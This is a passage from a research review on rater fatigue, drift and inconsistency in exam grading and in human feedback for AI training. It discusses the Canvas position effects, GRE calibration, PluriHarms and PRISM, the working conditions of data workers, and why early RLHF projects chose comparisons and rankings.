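Here $y$ is the standardised score, and $\beta_{\text{position}}$ is the effect of being in a particular block of ten, such as 21st to 30th, compared with the first ten. $X$ stands for student and course characteristics, including earlier grades and class size. The grader term accounts for some graders being stricter than others.

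The table gives the estimated change in score, in standard deviations. The second column covers all submissions, the third covers those graded in an order unrelated to the alphabet, and the fourth covers those graded from Z to A.

| Position in the pile | All submissions | Mixed order | Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
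| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

A drop of 0.21 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

The last column shows that scores fell through the pile even when a grader started at Z. If students with late surnames were just doing worse work, those scores would have risen, so the decline is tied to the grader's progress through the pile rather than to alphabetical order.

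Position in the pile is still not random. Students who hand work in late tend to be graded last and may have done worse work. When Pei and colleagues removed the latest tenth of submissions, the drop for the last block shrank from 0.21 to 0.18. Graders who choose their own order might also leave the most confusing papers until the end, which could explain why the decline is steeper in the mixed order. The researchers defined position by the last time a grader changed the grade, so an early paper counted as a late one if the grader went back and lowered its mark.

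### The surname gap

Using surnames avoids most of these problems, because a student's surname is fixed before they submit any work. When graders followed the alphabet, students whose surnames began with A were graded 8th on average and those with Z were graded 40th. Pei and colleagues compared these classes with classes graded in a mixed order. Alphabetical grading raised the scores of students with surnames from A to E by 0.016 SD and lowered those from U to Z by 0.017 SD, a gap of about 0.033 SD. When graders went from Z to A, students at the end of the alphabet had the advantage instead.

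The paper's text gives these surname effects as about 0.15 SD, but its regression table and chart both show effects about a tenth as large. The smaller figures are almost certainly right. UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), the university's account of the study, reports effects of 0.3 points up and 0.3 points down on a 100-point scale, a gap of 0.6 points. With the smaller figures, that gap is 0.033 SD, so a full SD is about 18 points, which is believable for grades. With the larger figures, an SD would be only about 2 points.

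The surname gap also provides a check on the position estimates. Pei and colleagues report the share of students from each part of the alphabet who fell into each block of ten. Combined with the second column of the table, those shares predict a gap of about 0.04 SD between the two ends of the alphabet. The predicted gap would be wider for strictly alphabetical classes, because the shares also include classes graded in a mixed order. The observed gap is 0.033 SD, so graders do seem to give lower scores as they go on, but probably by somewhat less than the regression suggests.

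Students also complained more about grades from late in the pile. Submissions in positions 51 to 60 led to about three more regrade requests per 1,000 than the first ten did. Pei and colleagues say they held the score constant, so low marks alone don't explain the difference. However, the way they defined position could create some of this pattern. If a grader changes a grade after a complaint, the submission moves to the end of the pile in the data, so the complaint would have caused the late position.

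The surname comparison gives weaker support here. Students with surnames from A to E made about 0.3 fewer requests per 1,000 in alphabetical classes than in mixed-order classes, but students with surnames from U to Z did not make significantly more.

### Fatigue, contrast or growing strictness

Scores can decline without grading becoming less accurate. The Canvas data include no expert scores to compare the grades with, so graders could in principle have been too generous at first and correct later. The students' complaints count against this, though students might also complain about grading that was strict but accurate.

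Another possible explanation is contrast between neighbouring papers. An average essay looks worse after a strong one and better after a weak one. This can make individual grades unfair, but about as many papers follow a weak one as a strong one, so the effect should largely cancel out over millions of submissions. It therefore can't easily explain a steady fall from the first block to the last.

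The largest drop in the Canvas data is between the last two blocks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that graders become stricter as they learn what good work looks like. After 20 papers, graders know the common mistakes and have seen a few excellent answers, so they may expect more from the 21st. But this learning should slow down as they grade more papers and surprises become rarer.

Fatigue fits the lack of levelling off, but it doesn't clearly explain why a tired grader would give lower marks. A grader too tired to notice mistakes might give higher ones. Mahshanian and Shahnazari found this pattern when four experienced Iranian teachers each marked the same 28 English essays. Two teachers started with the first essay and two with the last, so differences between the essays largely cancelled out. The teachers gave significantly higher scores to the last 12 essays they marked than to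 the first 16, and gave the highest scores to the last four.

The teachers also wrote fewer comments as they went on. *Raters' fatigue and their comments during scoring writing essays*, by Mahshanian, Eslami Rasekh and Ketabi, describes a marking session of almost three hours with the same design and no break. Comments on word choice became significantly less frequent after 16 essays, and comments on grammar after 20. Fewer comments and higher scores would be expected if the teachers were overlooking errors, but four teachers are too few to say how common this is.

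Whether fatigue raises or lowers scores may depend on how people mark. A tired grader who takes off points for each error will miss some errors and be more generous, while one who gives points for each good idea will miss some good ideas and be harsher. Mood could matter too. In the Canvas records, comments on the last block were 0.14 SD more negative and 0.08 SD less polite than on the first. Jiaxin Pei told UMSI News that the researchers suspect fatigue is a major cause, but their paper does not establish the mechanism and calls for laboratory experiments.

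The times at which papers were graded might partly show why scores decline, without a laboratory experiment. A grader can stop after 30 papers and do the rest the next morning. Scores should recover after such a break if fatigue causes the decline, but stay low if graders have learned to apply a stricter standard.

A recent statistical model separates some of these explanations for each rater. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, start from a formula much like Bradley-Terry. It gives the chance that a rater chooses score $k$ over the score just below it:

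$$P(k \text{ over } k-1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the work and $\delta$ is how good it has to be for this rater to prefer the higher score. The factor $\phi$ measures how sharply the rater distinguishes good work from bad, much like $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry model.

The model lets $\delta$ depend on the quality of the previous piece of work, to capture contrast, and lets $\phi$ rise or fall smoothly over the sequence, to capture learning or fatigue. A tired rater who becomes erratic would therefore look different from one who is always comparing each piece of work with the one before. Mignemi and colleagues tried the model on a smell test and on an assessment of health-care professionals, but nobody has yet published results for a large exam. The model would also need to be extended to fit the Canvas records, where graders' strictness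 changes steadily over the pile.

### Time away from scoring

Breaks of minutes or hours seem to help raters, but breaks of several days can make their scoring less accurate. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, studied raters of essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The more days a rater had been away, the less accurate their scores were when they came back. Raters probably forget gradually what separates a 3 from a 4 when they aren't scoring.

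Calibration, the test that ETS raters repeat before each shift, should refresh this memory. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) examined whether raters need it every day. In the study, 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays each. Calibrating on the first day helped for at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to reduce accuracy. However, the mix of essay scores differed from that of a real exam, and the results may depend on the type of essay question.

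These two GRE studies suggest that a testing organisation could calibrate raters after an absence instead of on a fixed schedule. A rater who scores every day may not need a calibration test each morning, but one returning after two weeks away probably needs one before scoring again. Nobody seems to have compared these two schedules directly.

Calibration also helps organisations decide who should score. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters took a 75-response test and then scored 100 more responses with known scores. Raters who did better on the test also scored more accurately afterwards. A test of only ten responses gave 87% of raters the same pass or fail result as the full test, which means about six of the 45 got a different result.

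Some programmes also fail anyone who is two or more points off on a single response. Ricker-Pedley found that this rule made short tests much worse at classifying raters. But in the 2017 records, raters who had made such an error while qualifying were later 0.02 points less accurate on average, a larger difference than that between day and evening shifts. A single large error may therefore be a reason to monitor a rater more closely, even if it's too unreliable a reason to reject one.

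### Detecting rater drift

Testing organisations check for rater drift by having raters re-score responses from earlier years. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the usual way of analysing these re-scores can give badly wrong results.

Raters can appear to have become much stricter when their standards are exactly the same. Suppose answers can get 1 or 2 points, one answer in ten deserves a 2, and raters get 10% of answers wrong in both years. In the first year, 18% of answers get a 2, and half of those 2s are mistakes. In the second year, the organisation has raters rescore 100 answers that got a 1 and 100 that got a 2. About 50 of the old 2s get a 2 again, and about 11 of the old 1s now get a 2, so the number of 2s falls from 100 to about 61.

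The false alarm comes from choosing equal numbers of 1s and 2s, which gives the sample too many answers that got a 2 by luck the first time. It disappears if the sample has the same mix of scores as the original exam, where 18% were 2s. But organisations often want extra examples of rare scores, to see whether raters still recognise them.

For such samples, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a fairer comparison, between the new raters and a second rater who independently scored some of the answers in the first year. In the example, that second rater would also have given a 2 to only half of the answers that got a 2 from the first. If the new raters do the same, the scoring has not changed. The researchers tested both this method and the usual one on 78,750 simulated combinations of conditions. The corrected tests gave a false alarm only about 2% of the time on average, and the best version detected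 real changes 79% of the time.

Drift in a well-monitored programme can be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by the company's staff, including Palermo, on three yearly rounds of an American exam. Maths scoring stayed about the same, raters became slightly stricter on short English answers, and the results for essays were mixed. Overall, drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales between 432 and 582 points wide.

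People who review AI systems face the same problem, but the system may be changing too. If an AI agent's scores fall over several months, either the agent has got worse or the reviewers have become stricter. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on every batch. This shows whether one reviewer is stricter than another, but not whether they have all changed in the same way. Rescoring saved outputs from an earlier month could show that, because those outputs have stayed the same.

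The reviewers in that study differed in strictness mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. They hardly differed on whether an event had happened, such as the video freezing, so questions about events may also be less prone to drift.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence for regular breaks comes from the TOEFL experiment, which tested them directly. Two-hour sessions are a reasonable starting point for similar work, though raters of long or disturbing material might need shorter ones.

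There is good evidence that grading in random order stops the same students from always being graded last, but the 55th student in the pile still gets a lower score than the fifth. King, a project leader at the Wharton School, reported in a post to other Canvas users that the software now lets graders randomize the order. This helps only the students whose graders turn the option on, and UMSI News suggests making it the default.

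When two people grade every paper, one can work through the pile forwards and the other backwards. On the Canvas estimates, a student in the first ten for one grader and the last ten for the other would lose 0.106 SD on average, and a student in the middle for both would lose 0.096 SD. The difference between the best and worst places in the pile would fall from 0.21 SD to about 0.01 SD, even if neither grader became more consistent. No one has tested this on real grades, and paying a second grader is expensive.

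Pre-scored responses measure raters' errors very well, but it is less certain how much they prevent them. Palermo thinks training and monitoring probably explain why raters in the 2017 records differed so little, but those records include no unmonitored raters for comparison. There is even less evidence for the feedback that raters receive after a mistake. *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* reports a telephone survey of 36 raters, who found feedback most useful when it was immediate, concise and specific. The survey did not measure whether such feedback made them more accurate.

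Raters' experience, education and place of work (office or home) made no difference to accuracy in the 2017 records. Since accuracy varied far more between responses than between raters, Palermo suggests using software to pick out responses that are likely to be hard to score and sending them to specialists. A clearer scoring guide might help too. Scores for the writing answers, which had a general rubric, were about 0.044 points less accurate than scores for the research answers, which had a rubric for each question. This gap is nearly four times the evening difference, though it may exist because writing quality is harder to judge.

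## Fatigue and low effort in AI labelling: records and workers' accounts

Testing organisations hide responses with known scores in the queue, so they can detect when a rater is tiring. Some companies that supply labels for AI training run similar checks but seldom publish the results. Most public evidence about tired or careless raters in AI training therefore comes from small academic datasets and raters' own accounts.

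### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) logged the time of every label in a project lasting about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana (a language of South Africa and Botswana), labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Researchers use such labels to train programs that detect opinions in text. This labelling is simpler than judging chatbot answers, but it also means reading one text after another and making a decision about each.

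The students practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this version of kappa assumes 20% agreement by chance, so pairs of students agreed on average on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). About seven in ten disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which can be hard to decide because Setswana political comment is often indirect or ironic.

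The students' runs of identical labels also got longer. They averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels during practice and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels appeared in random order, runs would average about 1.6 labels. If the share of positive tweets then dropped from 15% to 5%, the average would rise to about 1.8, even for a perfectly attentive rater.

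Speed did not predict agreement. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. The sharpest drop in agreement came after their speed had levelled off.

The best predictor was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

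| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

### Fatigue, exams or working side by side

Abdulmumin and colleagues think the students became less engaged as the project went on. They found little sign that the tweets had become harder. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and it was the same whether or not a language-detection program had ranked Setswana as the most likely language. They did not measure irony, which may matter more than length or language.

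The workload was light, so accumulated tiredness from labelling is not an obvious explanation. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, each student did roughly 9 to 20 hours of labelling in ten weeks, which an exam rater can do in two or three days. The students could still have become bored, or tired during a long session. They also had coursework to think about, as the fifth batch coincided with the tests and deadlines at the end of the university's first quarter, and the last one overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester.

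A third possibility is that the students worked side by side at first and separately later. Three people labelling at their own speeds would soon drift more than a minute apart, yet the students labelled a quarter of the tweets within a minute of one another. Only 120 tweets had gaps of between one minute and an hour. The students were probably sitting together or deliberately keeping pace. According to the paper, they worked independently and could not see one another's labels, but people in the same room can talk about a difficult tweet.

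If they did, the early kappa of 0.92 overstates how well three independent raters agree on this task. The average time between a tweet's first and last labels was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so most of the tweets whose labels were all added within a minute were probably early ones. Kappa in the fifth and seventh batches (0.64 and 0.60) was also close to the 0.65 for all tweets whose labels were added more than a day apart. The apparent decline could therefore mostly reflect a change in how the students arranged their work.

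The batch averages can't separate these explanations, because there were three student raters and they chose their own hours. The researchers have released the timestamps, so someone could compare tweets in the same batch that the students labelled minutes apart with those they labelled days apart. That would remove the effect of calendar time, but it wouldn't show who was tired.

The paper's main recommendation is to have raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label it together in a live session. But if working together raised agreement because the students influenced one another, live sessions would increase kappa without making the labels more accurate.

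### Good-enough answers and answers without an opinion

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they haven't thought about. One reason is satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer because a better one would take more effort. A rater who could have reached a sound judgement but prefers the longer leap-year answer without checking the date is satisficing.

A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, they often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no view and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" from 1 to 100 may also have no opinion and give a score anyway.

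Raters who satisfice and raters who have no preference both produce labels that look like any others, but the two problems need different remedies. More time or a shorter shift should reduce satisficing. Neither will help a rater who has no preference, so a developer would do better to drop the question or offer a "no preference" button.

### Measuring whether raters contradict themselves

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 requests, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

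Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include pairs that may have deserved different scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same reply, and the same model wrote both replies in 44 of those. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged only three to be equivalent. In each of the other four, one request was worse than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently.

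The stricter comparisons still show some large contradictions. One PRISM rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of the equivalent pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

The researchers sorted the 44 identical PRISM cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, opinions that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For instance, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task. In one, a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. The rater probably had not read the reply properly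 when giving it 47.

These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about such replies, but a rater clicking carelessly would have left the same scores. Context may also explain some differences, since PRISM's raters judged replies within whole conversations.

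### The harm verdicts that flipped

The paper's best-known result uses another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

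The random sets contain as many requests as the theme. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much for requests on one theme, such as privacy, as for requests picked at random. Most raters averaged below 1.

The half of the raters with the lower ratios rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether a request scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

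The effect appears smaller in the paper's appendix. Panels drawn only from the consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels drawn only from the inconsistent half did so on 11 requests. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which seems to be the source of the headline figure. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline requests, so a modest shift in average scores could change the verdict on many of them. The same filter would change far fewer verdicts on a dataset of clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests.

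A bigger problem is that the ratio measures how widely a rater's scores vary within a theme, and a careful rater's scores should vary because PluriHarms contains requests at every level of harm. Suppose one rater gives five requests about children scores of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 because each is more dangerous than the last. Another notices the word "children" and gives all five an 80. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the careless rater gets a much lower ratio. Filtering by this measure might remove some of the more careful raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

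### Burden or an unclear question?

Neither the Setswana study nor this reanalysis shows that effort or fatigue caused the poor labels. The PluriHarms results point at least as much to unclear questions. Li and colleagues defined the two ends of the scale with examples and told people to fill in the middle according to their own values. Raters had no trouble at the extremes, giving plainly harmful requests an average of 92 and plainly harmless ones an average of 7. Their ratings varied more on requests where thoughtful people could reasonably disagree or might change their minds.

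Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated that lasting differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between themes account for about half. The themes may differ mainly because some contain a wider range of requests than others, but the 11% figure makes it unlikely that a few lazy raters caused most of the inconsistency.

Low effort is still a possible explanation. The researchers argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation because the contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks. The checks in PluriHarms were three items that told raters to give a score within a certain range, and 8 of the 108 participants failed at least one. Such checks catch people who have stopped reading, but a tired rater can notice an odd instruction and still only glance at the next request. The study took a median of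 65 minutes, including 60 questions about values and personality, so a typical participant spent less than 26 seconds on each request.

The PluriHarms design could provide a better test, because each rater saw the requests in a different random order. If fatigue matters, a rater's scores for equivalent requests should differ more when both come late in the session than when both come early. If the wording is the problem, the difference should be about the same throughout. The reanalysis did not compare early and late ratings.

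### Time limits, pay and expertise

Raters' accounts describe working conditions that datasets leave out, and these conditions vary by employer. According to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies large companies, some firms that supply data work to technology companies typically employ or contract their workers, while others run platforms where people work by the project or task.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The workers had jobs such as rating search results and chatbot answers, and their median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third escalated or skipped tasks every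 week because of the time limit.

One rater for Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. The rater could take longer but would be paid for only five minutes. At the $14 an hour some Telus raters reported, spending ten minutes on a five-minute task cuts the real wage to $7 an hour. A former worker at the platform Outlier had to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text in five minutes. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

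Raters in a study by CH-Wang and colleagues needed almost seven minutes on average to compare two long answers to a hard question. With a five-minute limit on similar work, many raters would have to skip the task, work unpaid or guess.

Paying by the task creates similar pressure without a timer, because every minute spent checking a fact lowers the rater's hourly earnings. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that Chinese platforms often pay only after a checker confirms that the work meets a set standard. This should discourage careless labels, but people can also work for hours without pay, and it may encourage them to give the answer they expect the checker to want.

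Many raters also work outside their expertise. In the survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they weren't properly trained for. The report's headline figure of 87% seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the knowledge to judge. According to the union's report, Google changed this in late 2024 and told raters to judge the parts they understood. For the leap-year question, a rater who knew nothing about calendars might then judge only how clearly each answer was written.

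The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), describes a writer, Katya, who found work through the data company Mercor after losing her marketing career to AI. On her first project, she wrote questions, model answers and grading criteria. Each task took hours, and the project ended without warning after a few days. When Mercor offered her another, evaluating conversations between a chatbot and its users, she was afraid that it would disappear too. She joined a briefing at half past six on a Sunday evening and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

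Many raters are already tired when they start. More than half of the union's survey respondents had at least one other job, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes full-time employees who train AI in their off-hours. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that includes the right to take breaks, according to AFP (2025).

The companies' published replies deal mainly with who is responsible. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's Gemini, declined to comment to The Nation (2025) and later that year dismissed more than 200 raters, some of whom had complained about pay and conditions. Workers described timers of about five minutes, according to Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, a summary of a Wired report. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible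 for their working conditions. OpenAI, responding to similar complaints about data work, said it takes appropriate action over breaches of contract.

### What raters can and cannot know

Workers' testimony is good evidence of working conditions, especially of definite rules. Raters know whether they are timed, how long they get and whether they are paid for going over, and workers on different projects independently describe five-minute limits. The survey's percentages are less reliable. The organisers tested the survey on union members and then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

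Raters are much less able to say how the conditions affect their labels. They rarely learn the right answer, and half of those surveyed found the standards for judging their work somewhat unclear, while another 36% found them very unclear. Time pressure may also damage labels less than raters fear if they skip the tasks they can't finish, but the hard tasks would then go to whoever is willing to guess, which could do more damage.

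Some workers also described problems other than burden, which extra time would not solve. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of all bad or unusable work, and described guidelines that changed several times in quick succession. Other raters were frustrated that they had no way to give nuanced feedback that could improve the model.

### The records that would settle it

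To find out whether burden degrades AI feedback, researchers need to know who gave each label, how long it took, how far into a session it came, and how the same person labelled the same item at another time. They also need the items to come in random order, because accuracy could otherwise drop just because the hard items came last.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this (2026)*, a study of contrasting phrases in research papers, shows how these records help. Two people judged whether such phrases were annoying. The phrases came in random order, and each rater saw 80 of them again without being told. One rater gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One rater called 5.6% of a group of phrases annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this rater's standard had shifted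 between days rather than during a session. Without the random order, the researchers might have concluded that the phrases had become more annoying.

AI feedback datasets rarely allow such checks. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used ones lack repeated items or timing data. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models tired raters but found no measurements of the effect, so it assumes a size. In one example, performance drops by 2% at each of a series of thresholds spaced 50 labels apart.

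Collecting the records would be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart. On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds 500 labels and $250. Twenty repeats per person are too few to measure one rater's consistency precisely. For a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. But 500 repeats pooled across raters would usually reveal a ten-point drop in consistency between the first and second halves of a session.

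Companies probably have much of this information already. Telus raters work with a timer and get a weekly quality score from control tasks, and Mercor had Katya install monitoring software. Testing Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idea that distress changes what raters prefer would require the same private records. The most convincing evidence would come from a company that randomly gave some raters five minutes per task and others ten, then compared their accuracy on the control tasks.

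## Why AI developers collect comparisons, rankings and thumbs-up votes

AI companies keep most of their raters' records private, but several have published papers explaining why they chose a particular feedback format. If they chose it because of rater burden, those explanations should mention raters' time or effort. Many do mention time or cost, but often to explain a different decision, such as how many people judged each pair.

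### Why early projects gave up on scores

Modern RLHF builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a project by OpenAI and DeepMind that trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Each pair took them three to five seconds, so 5,000 labels took about five hours, or roughly $36 at the American minimum wage. The computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25.

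The researchers chose the length of the clips partly to save human time. Raters needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which raters didn't spend much of their time getting oriented. But they collected comparisons mainly because people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them.

Comparisons can also train a reward model better, regardless of how much effort they save raters. Christiano and colleagues replaced the raters with a program that knew each clip's true score. In the robot tasks, a reward model trained on the program's comparisons worked much better than one trained on the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

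OpenAI moved on to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers first asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10, which they thought could provide more information per label. But good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed. Scores also often clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. This concern about careless raters is almost the reverse of the usual argument about burden, because the more detailed format made low effort harder to detect. The researchers did not complain that ratings took too long.

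Ziegler and colleagues switched to showing raters four texts and asking for the best one. They give rater burden as a reason for showing four, since a rater has to read and understand the prompt only once to compare more answers. They asked raters to choose instead of score because of the problems with scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) criticises this kind of choice as coarse because it ignores the answers the rater did not pick.

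The new format did not stop raters from taking shortcuts. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise text, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is quick and helps to find accurate summaries. The researchers judged 55 of 60 summaries from these models accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from models trained on human-written summaries. But they wanted good summaries, and a rater who checks only for copying can't tell whether the model copied the right sentences.

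### A comparison that took minutes

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made the comparison more demanding. Before seeing the original Reddit post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Raters spent thousands of hours on the dataset's nearly 65,000 comparisons. Every thousand hours comes to about 56 seconds per comparison, so the average was probably at least two minutes.

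OpenAI paid these raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. The researchers cited earlier work on evaluating chatbots to justify using comparisons instead of scores. They usually collected only one label per pair "in order to maximize label throughput".

A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If everyone's errors were independent and the researchers made as many as the raters, the majority should have matched about 78% of the time. Most of the raters' errors therefore seem to have cancelled out, although this check can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. Removing the less reliable raters did not improve the reward model, and labels that raters were unsure about were still worth including. These results made it reasonable to collect more labels instead of checking each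 one.

### How one ranking becomes 36 comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest statement that speed influenced a format. For their InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT, the researchers had raters rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt "in order to speed up comparison collection".

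A ranking of $K$ answers settles which is better in every possible pair, and the number of pairs is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. If raters saw those 36 pairs separately, they would read 72 answers instead of nine. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how long a ranking took, but in Walland and Benton's experiment, each pair from a ranking took less than a fifth as long as a separate comparison.

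However, the pairs from a ranking are not independent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds no information. A ranking of nine answers can carry at most 18.5 bits, about half as much as 36 separate comparisons could. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If a rater misses a false claim in an answer and ranks that answer first instead of last, eight of the 36 pairs will be wrong.

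Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When they shuffled all the pairs together, each answer appeared in up to eight of them, and the reward model began to overfit, learning its training examples too closely, after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their errors:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

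Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores for the better and worse answer in each pair. Averaging over each prompt's pairs keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6. The dataset had about 33,000 prompts, which would produce between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but those totals greatly overstate the independent evidence.

Most InstructGPT comparisons also had only one rater, "for cost reasons". But when the researchers evaluated their models, they asked raters to score overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained made-up information. They dropped an earlier question about whether an answer was potentially harmful because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer.

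### Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first large project of this kind. Raters chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. The comparison took little extra work, because raters had to read a reply anyway before writing their next message.

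The researchers wanted the task to be intuitive and familiar. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would give as good a return on investment as a smaller one with more checking. They chose raters by how well they wrote, which was easier to check than their judgement. Raters on Upwork, a freelancing site, could easily be paid by the hour, and the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations there. But about 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where people worked much faster and were usually paid per task.

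Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred answers with broken web links, though they could have found the error with one click.

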